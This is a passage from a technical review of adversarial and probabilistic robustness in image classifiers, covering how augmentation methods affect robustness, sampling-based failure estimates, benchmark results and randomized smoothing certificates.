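Around the augmented images, the estimate fell as the probability of classical or GAN augmentation rose, but it increased with the probability of Mixup. The increase probably follows from how Mixup works. A network that learns to predict half "frog" and half "truck" on an even blend of the two has a decision boundary close to that blend, so the prediction should often change at random points around it. This doesn't show that the network is unstable on real photographs, so the test images are the better comparison.

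The third measure in the paper was an influence score, which estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image were given more weight. The scores varied more among augmented images than among the originals. With Mixup, augmented images also tended to harm predictions on attacked images more than predictions on ordinary ones.

The team concluded that the sphere estimate correlates strongly with risk under attack, but gave no correlation coefficient. They proposed the estimate as a measure of robustness. The evidence comes from 12 settings (four augmentation methods at three probabilities each), and the methods barely differ at the lowest probability.

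### The 2024 experiments

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and more methods. They added CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Besides Mixup and classical augmentation, they tested four newer methods:

- Manifold Mixup blends the numbers that the network computes in its early layers instead of the images.
- CutMix replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another.
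- CutOut blanks out a square of 16 × 16 pixels.
- Generated images come from a diffusion model. The team used them only for CIFAR-10, because no such set existed for CIFAR-100.

The tests used about 600 networks, trained with each method alone and in combination with classical augmentation, at ten probabilities from 0.1 to 1 and with three runs per setting.

The experiments tested two claims drawn from earlier work, that the newer methods increase adversarial robustness and that the share of augmented images makes little difference. Earlier studies had combined the newer methods with classical augmentation, and some had added adversarial training, so it was unclear which of these had produced the gains. Most had also tried only one augmentation probability.

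The main attacks used an l2 radius of 0.1 and an l-infinity radius of 1/255, a fifth and an eighth of the usual values. The team chose radii just large enough to show differences between the networks. At the usual l2 radius of 0.5, every CIFAR-10 network failed on at least about 98% of test images.

The table gives their overall assessment of each method, compared with training without any augmentation.

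| Method | Robustness, used alone | Accuracy, used alone | Robustness, with classical | Accuracy, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | much worse | slightly worse | slightly better | much better |
| Manifold Mixup | much worse | much better | slightly better | much better |
| CutMix | much worse | much better | slightly better | much better |
| CutOut | slightly worse | slightly better | much better | much better |
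| Generated images | unchanged | much worse | slightly better | slightly better |
| Classical only | much better | much better | n/a | n/a |

They rejected both claims. None of the newer methods clearly improved robustness on its own, and three made it much worse. Classical augmentation alone did at least as well as any combination, so it probably accounts for the gains that earlier studies credited to the newer methods. Adding Mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix or generated images to classical augmentation seems to have reduced robustness somewhat. The share of augmented images also affected robustness, especially for the newer methods used alone, although CutOut was largely unaffected.

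Mixup lowered the error of ResNet-50 in the 2020 study but slightly raised that of ResNet-18 in the 2024 study. The general conclusion still holds, because CutMix and Manifold Mixup made the 2024 networks more accurate and less robust.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also looked for a cause in the augmented images by comparing them with two sets of images that Ilyas and colleagues had built from CIFAR-10. One set keeps the features that a robust network relies on, and the other keeps features that an ordinary network relies on, which predict the label but mean nothing to people. For 53% of Mixup images and 54% of CutMix images, the most similar image was in the non-robust set, compared with 13% for classical augmentation.

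This result is weak evidence that CutMix pushes networks towards non-robust features, because CutMix images were also the most likely to have their nearest neighbour in the robust set (30%, against 9% for classical augmentation). Few CutMix images had another CutMix image as their nearest neighbour, so most of their neighbours came from the robust or non-robust set. Among neighbours from those two sets, the non-robust share is 64% for CutMix and 60% for classical augmentation.

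### The estimate is far below the risk

The most direct test of the sphere estimate is a set of plots comparing it with risk under attack. The table gives the approximate ranges, with the estimate taken at a radius of 0.1.

| Data | Sphere estimate | Risk under attack, l2 radius 0.1 | Risk under attack, l-infinity radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% to 1.0% | 50% to 95% | 60% to 95% |
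| CIFAR-100 | 1.0% to 4.5% | 70% to 95% | 84% to 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the l2 attack succeeded on at least half of the test images for every network, while the estimate never exceeded about 1%. The risk is therefore at least 50 times the estimate, and a stronger attack could only increase this ratio. On CIFAR-100, the risk is at least 15 times the estimate.

The two quantities define failure differently, but this difference can explain a gap no larger than the misclassification risk, which was at most about 18% for the CIFAR-10 networks. Subtracting this risk from the lowest risk under attack still leaves a prediction-change risk of at least 32%, more than 30 times the highest estimate.

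Geometry predicts a gap of this size. In the earlier flat-boundary example, the risk was 50% and the estimate was 0.36%, which is close to the lower end of the plotted range.

Enlarging the sphere doesn't close the gap. In further plots, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues kept the l2 attack at a radius of 0.1 but computed the estimate at other radii. At a radius of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 estimates were about 2% to 5.5%. At the largest plotted radius, at least ten times the attack's, they reached only about 14%. The claim that the estimate approximates the prediction-change risk is inconsistent with the study's own data.

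The sphere estimates span the same range in the plots for the l-infinity attack as in those for the l2 attack, so the l-infinity plots appear to compare an l2 estimate with an l-infinity attack. If so, they test whether an l2 estimate can rank networks by robustness to l-infinity attacks, and they don't test an l-infinity estimate.

### How well the estimate ranks networks

The claim that the estimate ranks networks has more support. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues say the estimate correlates highly with risk under attack in all the main plots, but again give no coefficient. In a summary in their appendix, they grade each method, used alone, on both measures.

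| Method | Sphere estimate | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | low | low |
| Generated images | medium | low |
| Manifold Mixup | medium | medium |
| CutOut | medium | high |
| CutMix | high | high |
| Mixup | high | high |

The sphere estimate and the risk under attack never rank two methods in opposite orders. But generated images, Manifold Mixup and CutOut all get the same grade on the estimate, although their risks under attack range from low to high. The estimate separates the best methods from the worst but does little to distinguish those in between. The grades are also rough, since CutOut has a higher risk than Manifold Mixup in this summary, while Manifold Mixup harms robustness much more in the main results.

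Part of the correlation could come from the difference between networks trained with classical augmentation and the others. Those trained with it are clearly more robust. If they also have lower estimates, the correlation over all networks will be high even if the estimate ranks networks poorly within each group. Separate correlation coefficients for the two groups would show whether the estimate also works within each group.

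Accuracy could also explain some of it. Networks make more errors and have higher estimates on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and an image that is hard for a network to classify is likely to be close to a decision boundary. Accuracy can't explain all of it, because CutMix made networks more accurate but their estimates were still high. Neither study checked whether the estimate predicts robustness better than the ordinary error rate.

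The sphere estimate can rank networks correctly even when its values are far too small. Suppose every margin of one network is twice the corresponding margin of another. If the boundaries are flat, the network with the larger margins has a lower sphere estimate, and its prediction-change risk is no higher at any radius. Networks with similar designs, trained on the same images without adversarial attacks, may differ in roughly this way.

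However, at a radius of 0.1 the estimate mostly reflects images with margins of about 0.002. It ranks networks correctly only if those with more images very close to the boundary also have more images within 0.1 of it. Adversarial training might change the distribution of margins so that this no longer holds, and neither study includes an adversarially trained network. Both studies also use only residual networks and small photographs, so they provide no evidence that the estimate correctly ranks networks of different kinds.

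### Augmentation combined with adversarial training

In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix, CutOut and Mixup can all improve robustness when used within adversarial training, at the usual perturbation budgets. That setup may explain why their findings seem to conflict with the 2024 results.

Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack starts to fall on test images during training while it keeps rising on training images. Several earlier studies had found that augmentation beyond random cropping did not help. Rebuffi and colleagues got it to work by combining it with weight averaging, in which the final network uses a running average of the weights that moves 0.1% of the way towards the current weights after each training step.

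The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a WideResNet-28-10 classified correctly under strong attacks at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

CutMix was about three points better than cropping with weight averaging, but no better without it. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to differences between snapshots of the network taken late in training. With CutMix, accuracy under attack stays level during this period, but the images the network gets right keep changing. Three snapshots of one run each made, on average, 888 errors in 10,000 that neither of the others made. Averaging the weights combines such snapshots, much as a vote would. When robust overfitting sets in, the later snapshots are worse and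 averaging helps less.

The largest network trained with CutMix reached 60.07% at this l-infinity radius and 76.66% at an l2 radius of 128/255, which is 2.93 and 2.16 points more than the same architecture trained with cropping. In the earlier preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 64.20% at the l-infinity radius by adding generated images.

Mixup helped much less, improving on cropping by 0.91 points. It worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends stay close to an original image, and did worse as α grew. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used α = 1 in both of their studies, so some of the harm they found may come from blending too strongly.

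In its overview of earlier work, the 2024 paper lists Rebuffi's results as no change in robustness for CutMix and a decrease for Mixup. This resembles what Rebuffi and colleagues found without weight averaging, but with averaging both methods improved robustness. The two sets of experiments are compatible because only one used adversarial training. Without it, augmentation changes how a network fails at a radius of 0.1 but leaves it almost defenceless at 0.5. With it, the right augmentation adds a few points to the robustness of a network that already withstands most attacks at 0.5.

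### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In later work, Mixup's effect varied by dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that Mixup raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 0.43% to 6.22%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it lowered accuracy from 9.78% to 1.36%.

They attribute most of Mixup's gain on CIFAR-10 to its soft labels. Without soft labels, Mixup's accuracy in their robustness test was 3.91%, slightly below the 4.60% of ordinary training. Adding soft labels to ordinary training raised its accuracy to 16.67%. These figures seem to come from a weak one-step gradient attack. Mixup's accuracy was 21.43% under the one-step attack and 6.22% under the many-step one, so much of the apparent benefit disappears under the stronger attack.

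The CIFAR-100 results need more caution. Every network was more accurate under projected gradient descent than under the one-step attack. An attack with more steps should lower accuracy at least as much as a single step, so either the budgets differed or the stronger attack was not working properly.

Wang and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that AugMix, which blends several altered versions of one image, harms robustness when used alone. The 2024 study did not test AugMix. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues found that AugMix raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 0.43% to 4.75%.

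Accuracy and robustness can also move in opposite directions on images other than ordinary photographs. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 augmentation methods for recognising people by the veins in their palms or fingers. Methods that mix several images generally gave the best recognition. On one palm dataset, Mixup raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.45% to 95.27%. But the mixing methods were often vulnerable to adversarial changes, which is a serious drawback in a security system.

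Researchers also disagree about how close augmented images should be to the originals. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) recommends that new methods produce many images near each original, and uses the density of such images to predict which combinations will help. Rebuffi's result for Mixup fits this advice, but the CutMix result does not, because CutMix worked best with patches about 20 pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide, which change the picture greatly. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that a pasted patch keeps its fine detail, while blending two whole images destroys it.

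## Measures between the random average and the worst case

The sphere estimate is far too low to approximate adversarial risk, but the average flip fraction it estimates is useful in itself. If the changes come from a noisy sensor rather than an opponent, an input's flip fraction is the probability that noise changes its prediction. Some researchers have built measures directly on this average, while others start from it and move gradually towards the worst case.

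### When noise is the threat

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* takes the corrupted-instance risk and replaces the worst allowed change with a random one. The result is the error rate under noise,

R_noise = P(f(X + δ) ≠ l(X)), with δ drawn from a chosen noise distribution.

It differs from the average flip fraction by at most the misclassification risk R, because the two counts can disagree only on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

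The paper argues for this measure with the example of networks that diagnose disease from medical scans, where imperfect equipment adds random noise. Suppose one network withstands every small change on 80% of scans, but noise causes errors half of the time on the other 20%, so it misdiagnoses 10% of noisy scans. A second network is fully robust on far fewer scans but withstands 95% of random changes overall, so it misdiagnoses 5%. The first network would score better on adversarial risk, although it makes twice as many misdiagnoses.

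R_noise also takes little compute to estimate. One noisy copy of each test image is often enough, for the same reason that the sphere estimate gains little from a thousand points per image. Adding fresh noise to every training image also takes almost no extra compute.

### Estimating very small flip fractions

One noisy copy is not enough to estimate the flip fraction of a particular image when that fraction is one in a million. Plain sampling would need about a hundred million points to produce a hundred flips. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) solves this problem with adaptive multilevel splitting, a statistical method that breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

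The method needs a score that shows how close a point is to a changed prediction. Webb and colleagues use the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the original label, so the prediction changes when this difference reaches zero. The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Draw N random points from the ball around the image and compute their scores.
2. Find the level that the best tenth of the points reach.
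3. Discard the other points and copy the survivors at random until there are N points again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the ball or takes the score below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the points have a score of zero or more.

Each round before the last multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last multiplies it by the share of points whose prediction has changed. For example, suppose N = 1,000 and the best tenth of the points reach −6.0 in the first round, −3.1 in the second and −1.2 in the third. In the fourth and last round, 230 points have a changed prediction, so the estimated flip fraction is 0.1³ × 0.23 = 0.00023. A plain sample of 1,000 points would contain no flips about 79% of the time.

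If the event is ten times rarer, the method needs one more round, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many points. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with a flat boundary, a margin of 0.1 and a radius of 0.5, the flip fraction is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. With ideal sampling, the first three levels are at distances of 0.012, 0.021 and 0.028 towards the boundary, and the method reaches the boundary after 28 rounds.

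The method still needs many classifications. Webb and colleagues typically used 10,000 points and up to 1,000 moves per point, or up to ten million classifications per round. The 28 rounds would take up to 280 million classifications for one image, so the method is better suited to studying a few images closely than to evaluating a whole test set.

They first tested splitting on a small network that decides whether two cars will collide, for which other researchers had specified 500 properties. Formal verification had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found a violation for all 172, while plain sampling with ten billion points missed the 8 rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever plain sampling was feasible. Splitting took 5 to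 15 minutes per estimate there, compared with an hour for plain sampling.

The estimates can be biased if copies of the same survivor, which start at the same point, don't make enough moves to spread out. CIFAR-10 images needed more moves than MNIST digits, which have a quarter as many coordinates. The search also depends on the score rising on the way to a failure. If a region of failures is so narrow that the points around it score no higher than any others, the score can't guide the copies there.

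If no change can flip the prediction, the rounds would go on forever, so Webb and colleagues stop when the estimate falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and report zero. They acknowledge that harmful points can still exist when their total probability is smaller than this or exactly zero, and that against an effective adversary the distance to the closest harmful point may matter more than the probability.

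Another experiment tracked flip fractions while an MNIST network was trained for provable robustness at l-infinity radii up to 0.1. The network was already mostly robust at 0.1 before this training. The training improved the flip fractions at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 they began to worsen after about 20 passes over the data. Training for worst-case robustness at one radius can therefore make a network less stable under larger random changes.

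### Formulas in place of samples

Han and colleagues found that plain sampling needs around 10,000 points per input, and they replaced most of the sampling with a formula. For a linear classifier with two labels and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the flip fraction is exactly 1 − Φ(margin/σ).

With more than two labels, noise can cross several boundaries at once, so adding the probabilities of crossing each one counts some points more than once. Suppose an input is one σ from each of two boundaries. The chance of crossing each boundary is 15.9%, and the sum is 31.7%. The true flip fraction is 29.2% if the boundaries are at right angles and 15.9% if they coincide. Han and colleagues account for the overlap with a multivariate normal distribution, whose correlations encode the angles between the boundaries.

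For a neural network, the two estimators apply the formula to a linear approximation. The Taylor estimator uses the network's scores and gradients at the input. It divides the predicted label's lead over each other label by the length of that lead's gradient to approximate the distance to each boundary. The other estimator averages the scores and gradients over noisy copies of the input, and five copies are enough for it to converge. It was more accurate because averaging takes some of the boundary's curvature into account.

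For 50 CIFAR-10 images and an 18-layer network, plain sampling took about 20 minutes on a graphics card, while the Taylor estimator took 2 seconds and the averaging estimator 6 seconds. The paper's text reports speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, which don't match these runtimes. Both estimators become less accurate as the noise grows, because the network is only roughly linear near the image. They stay accurate over a wider range of noise levels for networks trained to have small gradients.

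Fast estimation makes it practical to compare individual images and classes. Han and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network was considerably more stable on frogs than on airplanes, a difference that an average over the test set would hide. The network's confidence was a poor substitute for the flip fraction.

Han and colleagues checked the formulas against plain samples of 10,000 points, so the tests provide little evidence about their accuracy for flip fractions far below one in 10,000. The formulas estimate margins as an intermediate step. A researcher can estimate the prediction-change risk as the fraction of these margins below ε, without converting them into noise probabilities. The result would be rough, since the margins come from a linear approximation.

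### A dial from the average to the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, treat the average and the worst case as two ends of one scale. Let ℓ(δ) be the network's loss after a change δ. Their measure is the functional q-norm

(E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q),

where the average runs over random allowed changes. With q = 1 it is the ordinary average loss. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit the norm equals the maximum loss over the ball, apart from sets with zero probability.

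For example, if the loss is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, the norm is p^(1/q), where p is the flip fraction. The table gives this norm for three of the earlier CIFAR-10 inputs at a radius of 0.5.

| Margin | Flip fraction (q = 1) | q = 10 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | 0.04% | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.001 | 0.52 |

All three inputs count fully towards the prediction-change risk, and all have a substantial value at q = 100. A large q can also correct a wrong ranking. In the earlier example, the sphere estimate ranked a classifier with a risk of 100% as more robust than one with a risk of 2%. With q = 100, they score about 0.52 and 0.02, which is the right order.

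Plain sampling can't estimate the norm for large q, because the value depends on points that it almost never hits. Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. The identity behind it is

log E[ℓ^q] = ∫ (average of log ℓ when each point has a weight proportional to ℓ^t) dt, taken from t = 0 to q.

At t = 0 all points have equal weight. As t grows, a random walk moves the sample towards points with high loss, much as the copies move in multilevel splitting. The method adds up the average log loss as t increases. It needs a loss that is always positive, such as the usual training loss, so it would not work with the flip counts in the table.

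The main practical objection to q is that it has no natural unit. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al., 2022) notes that such parameters have no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting network, which makes them hard to choose or interpret.

Robey and colleagues instead set a small tolerance ρ and count an input as robust if the network is wrong on at most that share of the random changes. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of tolerance for verification. For example, an input with an error rate of 0.3% passes at ρ = 1% but fails at ρ = 0.1%. A tolerance is easier to explain than q because it is an accepted failure rate.

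*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies a gradual version of this rule for problems with two labels. If p is the error rate of an input under random changes, the loss is

min(p/ρ, 1).

An input with p = 0.1% has a loss of 0.1 at ρ = 1% and the full loss of 1 at ρ = 0.1%. As ρ approaches zero, the loss approaches 1 for every input with a positive error rate, which is almost the worst-case rule.

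The paper also gives a number of training examples that is enough to make the measured loss reliable for new data. This number grows roughly as 1/ρ², so reducing the tolerance ρ from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about a hundred. Fewer examples may be enough, but the result fits the general pattern that guarantees get harder to obtain as the measure approaches the worst case.

Adding a tolerance does not fix random sampling at small budgets. An input with a margin of 0.1 and a flip fraction of 2 × 10⁻²⁹ passes at any tolerance that plain sampling could check in practice.

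Adversarial sparsity, from Olivier and Raj (2023), is another way to estimate how common harmful changes are. According to Rossolini, it does this with attacks restricted to certain directions. If harmful changes are common, an attack succeeds even when it can search only within a small angle of a randomly chosen direction.

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the shortest route to a flat boundary. An attack that starts from a random direction must therefore turn by about arcsin(a/ε) to reach the boundary, where a is the margin and ε is the radius. At a radius of 0.5, that is 2.3 degrees for a margin of 0.02, 11.5 degrees for 0.1 and 53 degrees for 0.4. The fraction of random points that flip the label is practically zero for the last two margins, so it can't separate them, but the angle can. Like any estimate that uses an attack, the measured angle depends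 on the attack's quality.

### Noise that leans towards an attack

Rossolini asks how typical a successful attack is of random changes of the same size. He takes the direction v, a vector of length 1, of a change that an attack found. He then draws a Gaussian vector with mean κv instead of zero, scales it to the size of the attack's change and checks the prediction. The directional perturbation risk is the error rate over many such draws.

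The parameter κ (kappa) controls how strongly the noise leans towards the attack. With κ = 0 and the l2 norm, the points are uniform on the sphere, as in the sphere estimate. As κ grows, they gather around the attack's own direction, and the error rate approaches the attack's success rate. In d dimensions, the average share of the change's length that lies along v is about

κ / √(d + κ²).

Rossolini uses κ = d^(1/4) as the reference value. For ImageNet images with 150,528 coordinates, this is about 19.7, so the noise's component in the attack's direction is about 5% of its length.

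The table gives his results for ResNet-50 at an l2 budget of 1.0, from 2,000 random ImageNet validation images with 256 draws per image. The last column is the κ at which the average error rate first reaches 25%.

| Attack | Attack succeeds | Errors in noise at reference κ | κ for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 99.9% | 5.3% | 68 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 96.6% | 5.6% | 69 |
| PGN (adds noise and a flatness penalty) | 99.7% | 7.1% | 50 |
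| MI-FGSM (ten steps with momentum) | 97.9% | 11.3% | 34 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 80.1% | 11.7% | 39 |
| DN, Rossolini's own attack | 95.7% | 12.8% | 31 |

The 20-step attack succeeds on almost every image, but noise concentrated around its direction causes errors about one time in 20. The single-step attack is much weaker, yet noise around its direction causes errors more than twice as often. The same pattern appears at other budgets and on other networks. On CIFAR-10, at an l2 budget of 0.5 and a reference κ of about 7, the 20-step attack fooled a ResNet-32 on 99.9% of images, and the noise caused errors 6.3% of the time.

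The directional noisy attack (DN) searches for directions with a broad region of errors around them. At each of its ten steps, it draws ten noisy points around the current direction, averages their gradients and uses the average to update the direction. On the three convolutional ImageNet networks, DN had the highest error rate at the reference κ at every budget tested, but its attack success was lower. On ViT-B, the single-step attack did about as well as DN at the smaller budgets, and DN's success rate at an l2 budget of 1.0 was 54.4%, compared with 86.6% for 20-step PGD.

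If the boundary were flat and v were the shortest route to it, noise at the reference κ would move each image about 0.05 towards the boundary, and noise at κ = 68 about 0.17. Almost all errors would then come from images with margins below those distances. Changing κ would be much like changing the budget of a worst-case test, and the error rate at κ would approximate the prediction-change risk at a much smaller radius. Real attack directions aren't exactly the shortest route, which may be why the error rates differ so much between attacks. PGD, for example, uses its whole budget to raise the loss, and the resulting direction may point away from the nearest boundary.

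Rossolini calls the reference value statistically plausible because the random part of the vector is far longer than the part along v. The random part is longer, but a uniformly random direction almost never has so large a component along v. Before scaling, that component is a standard normal number, so a value of 19.7 is about 20 standard deviations from the mean. Noise at the reference κ is therefore far more dangerous than truly random noise, though it still causes few errors. Rossolini presents the value only as a convenient reference point. He also finds that the ranking of images by risk at the reference κ resembles their ranking under uniform noise, but the resemblance fades quickly as κ increases.

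He also ran a direct random search on ResNet-50, with up to 700,000 random changes per image at several l-infinity radii. An image counted as misclassified if at least one change caused an error, so this is the any-flip share with a very large n. The search still found far fewer failures than the attacks did at small radii and caught up only at large ones. If an image shows no errors in 700,000 random changes, its error rate is below about four in a million with 95% confidence, but an attack may still find an error immediately.

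The comparison may be somewhat unfair to random search. Rossolini approximates uniform points on the l-infinity sphere by scaling Gaussian vectors, which leaves most coordinates close to zero. If the search used such vectors on ImageNet images, its noise was two to three times weaker than uniform noise at the same radius.

At κ = 5, the images with a high error rate were mostly those the network classified with low confidence, and confident predictions remained stable. From about κ = 50, many confident predictions failed too. Confidence may therefore help identify images at risk from noise, though it does not protect against attacks.

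### Whether adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes to the input. It covers 229 networks, seven datasets and 13 training methods. Its main finding is that adversarial training, which is designed for the worst case, usually improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, while training on random noise improves only the latter.

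Their noise scores count only the images that a network classifies correctly without noise, which matters because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. The table gives their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise with l-infinity radii of 0.03 and 0.12, or about 8 and 31 grey levels. The last two columns multiply the noise scores by ordinary accuracy to approximate the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly in noise. This leaves out the few errors that noise happens to correct.

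| Training | Correct, unaltered | Correct under AutoAttack | Stays correct, 0.03 | Stays correct, 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |
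| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

KL-PGD builds its attacks from the difference between a model's predictions on the original and attacked images. AT-PR trains on attacked images chosen for the large region of errors around them.

Adversarial training clearly makes correct predictions more stable. But at a radius of 0.03, the PGD network's accuracy on all noisy images is about nine points lower than the ordinary network's, because its accuracy without noise is 11 points lower. At 0.12, the PGD network is far ahead. Training on Gaussian noise does better than training on uniform noise. By the same calculation, Gaussian training gives an accuracy of about 89.8% at a radius of 0.08, against 82.1% for PGD training, and the two are level at 0.12.

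This explains an apparent conflict with *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, in which noise training did better than adversarial training on random noise. That paper counted all images. Its table for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 gives test accuracy, with radii in approximate grey levels.

| Training | Unaltered | Noise, 8 levels | Noise, 25 levels | PGD attack, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
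| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise, 8 levels | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise, 25 levels | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial, 8 levels | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Adversarial training comes within three to four points of the best method for each noise level, but it is slightly worse than ordinary training at the smaller noise level. It also took about six times as long as noise training.

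Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target random noise. Their results support this when the noise is strong or an attacker is also a concern. The support is weaker for mild noise alone, where noise training keeps nearly all of the ordinary accuracy and takes 3 seconds per pass over the data instead of 30.

The tolerance-based method of Robey and colleagues, which trains on the worst part of a sample of random changes, did less well in the benchmark. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, claims that the method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, but PRBench measured 61 seconds per pass on this network, about twice the time of PGD training. The trained network kept 41.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack but 0% under an attack with a different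 loss, so the first figure reflects the weakness of the PGD attack rather than real robustness.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives less weight to extreme worst-case points during training. It reports higher probabilistic robustness than PGD training, TRADES and AT-PR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, especially at larger radii, with a slight loss of accuracy under attack. If independent tests confirm this, designing training methods specifically for random noise is worthwhile after all.

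### Replacing worst-case measures

One argument for replacing the worst case with a probability of failure is that almost no useful network is robust to every small change on every input, and many applications can accept a small, known failure rate. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will not be perfectly robust and is probably too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Knowing the probability of failure helps with that decision more than knowing that harmful changes exist.

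Robustness to noise also generalizes better to new images than adversarial robustness does. In the experiments with the wide residual network, adversarial training gave 67.3% accuracy under attack on the training images and 40.1% on the test images. For ordinary accuracy and accuracy in noise, the gap between training and test images was at most nine points for any training method. The paper's theory is consistent with these results. Its bound on the gap for noise grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, while a related quantity for adversarial risk grows at least with the square root of the input's dimension.

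One argument against replacing the worst case with a probabilistic measure is that the measure is only as reliable as its noise model. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* objects that the noise distribution is rarely known in practice, and proposes learning a pessimistic one. Without limits, this distribution would put all its weight on the single most harmful point, which is the worst case again, so the result depends on the limits chosen.

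Testing a network on several standard noise distributions is less reassuring than it seems. In PRBench, the ordinary network's scores under Gaussian and Laplace noise differ by about one point or less at every radius, as expected from Han's result on independent noise in high dimensions. None of these distributions represents blur, fog or compression, which change neighbouring pixels together.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many inputs the system processes. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and noise independently causes an error in 1% of them, the system makes a mistake about every three seconds.

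The strongest reason to keep worst-case measures is that a network can pass a strict noise test and still have no resistance to an attacker. In PRBench, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network met a 1% tolerance at a radius of 0.03 on 89.8% of the images it classified correctly, but under AutoAttack it classified none of the test images correctly. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* describes its measure as a complement to adversarial risk, not a replacement, and Rossolini recommends reporting directional risk alongside attack success rates.

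## Randomized smoothing as a guarantee obtained from random samples

Counting a network's errors in noise can't give an upper bound on its adversarial risk, because the network may fail at points that the random samples miss. But the same counts can bound the risk of a second classifier that takes a vote over the network's answers to many noisy copies of the input, a construction called randomized smoothing. Lecuyer and others and Li and others had proved guarantees for it, but with smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can justify.

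### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Start with any classifier f, which Cohen and colleagues call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + z) = c) is largest,

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If f labels 80% of the noisy copies of a picture "frog" and 20% "cat", then g labels the picture "frog", whatever f says about the picture itself.

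Let p be the probability of the most common label under the noise. If p is above 1/2, g gives the same label to every input within an l2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. This is slightly more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and the theorem assumes nothing about f.

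A more general version also uses the probability q of the second most common label:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The simpler formula sets q to its largest possible value, 1 − p, which can give a much smaller radius than the general formula. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the simpler formula gives 0.25σ, while the general one gives 0.77σ.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

Let A be the set of points that f labels "frog", and let p be the probability that noise centred at x lands in A. We want to know how small the probability of landing in A can become when an attacker moves the centre to x + δ.

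At a noisy point x + z, the ratio of the new probability density to the old one is

exp(δ·z/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

This ratio increases with δ·z, so the move raises the probability of points farther along δ and lowers it for points behind. The set that loses the most probability is therefore a half-space, which contains all the points with δ·z below some threshold and is bounded by a flat surface at right angles to δ.

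No other set with the same starting probability keeps less probability after the move. Any such set leaves out part of the half-space and includes an equally probable part of the region beyond it. The added points have higher ratios than the omitted ones, so the set keeps more probability after the move. Cohen and colleagues note that the argument is similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

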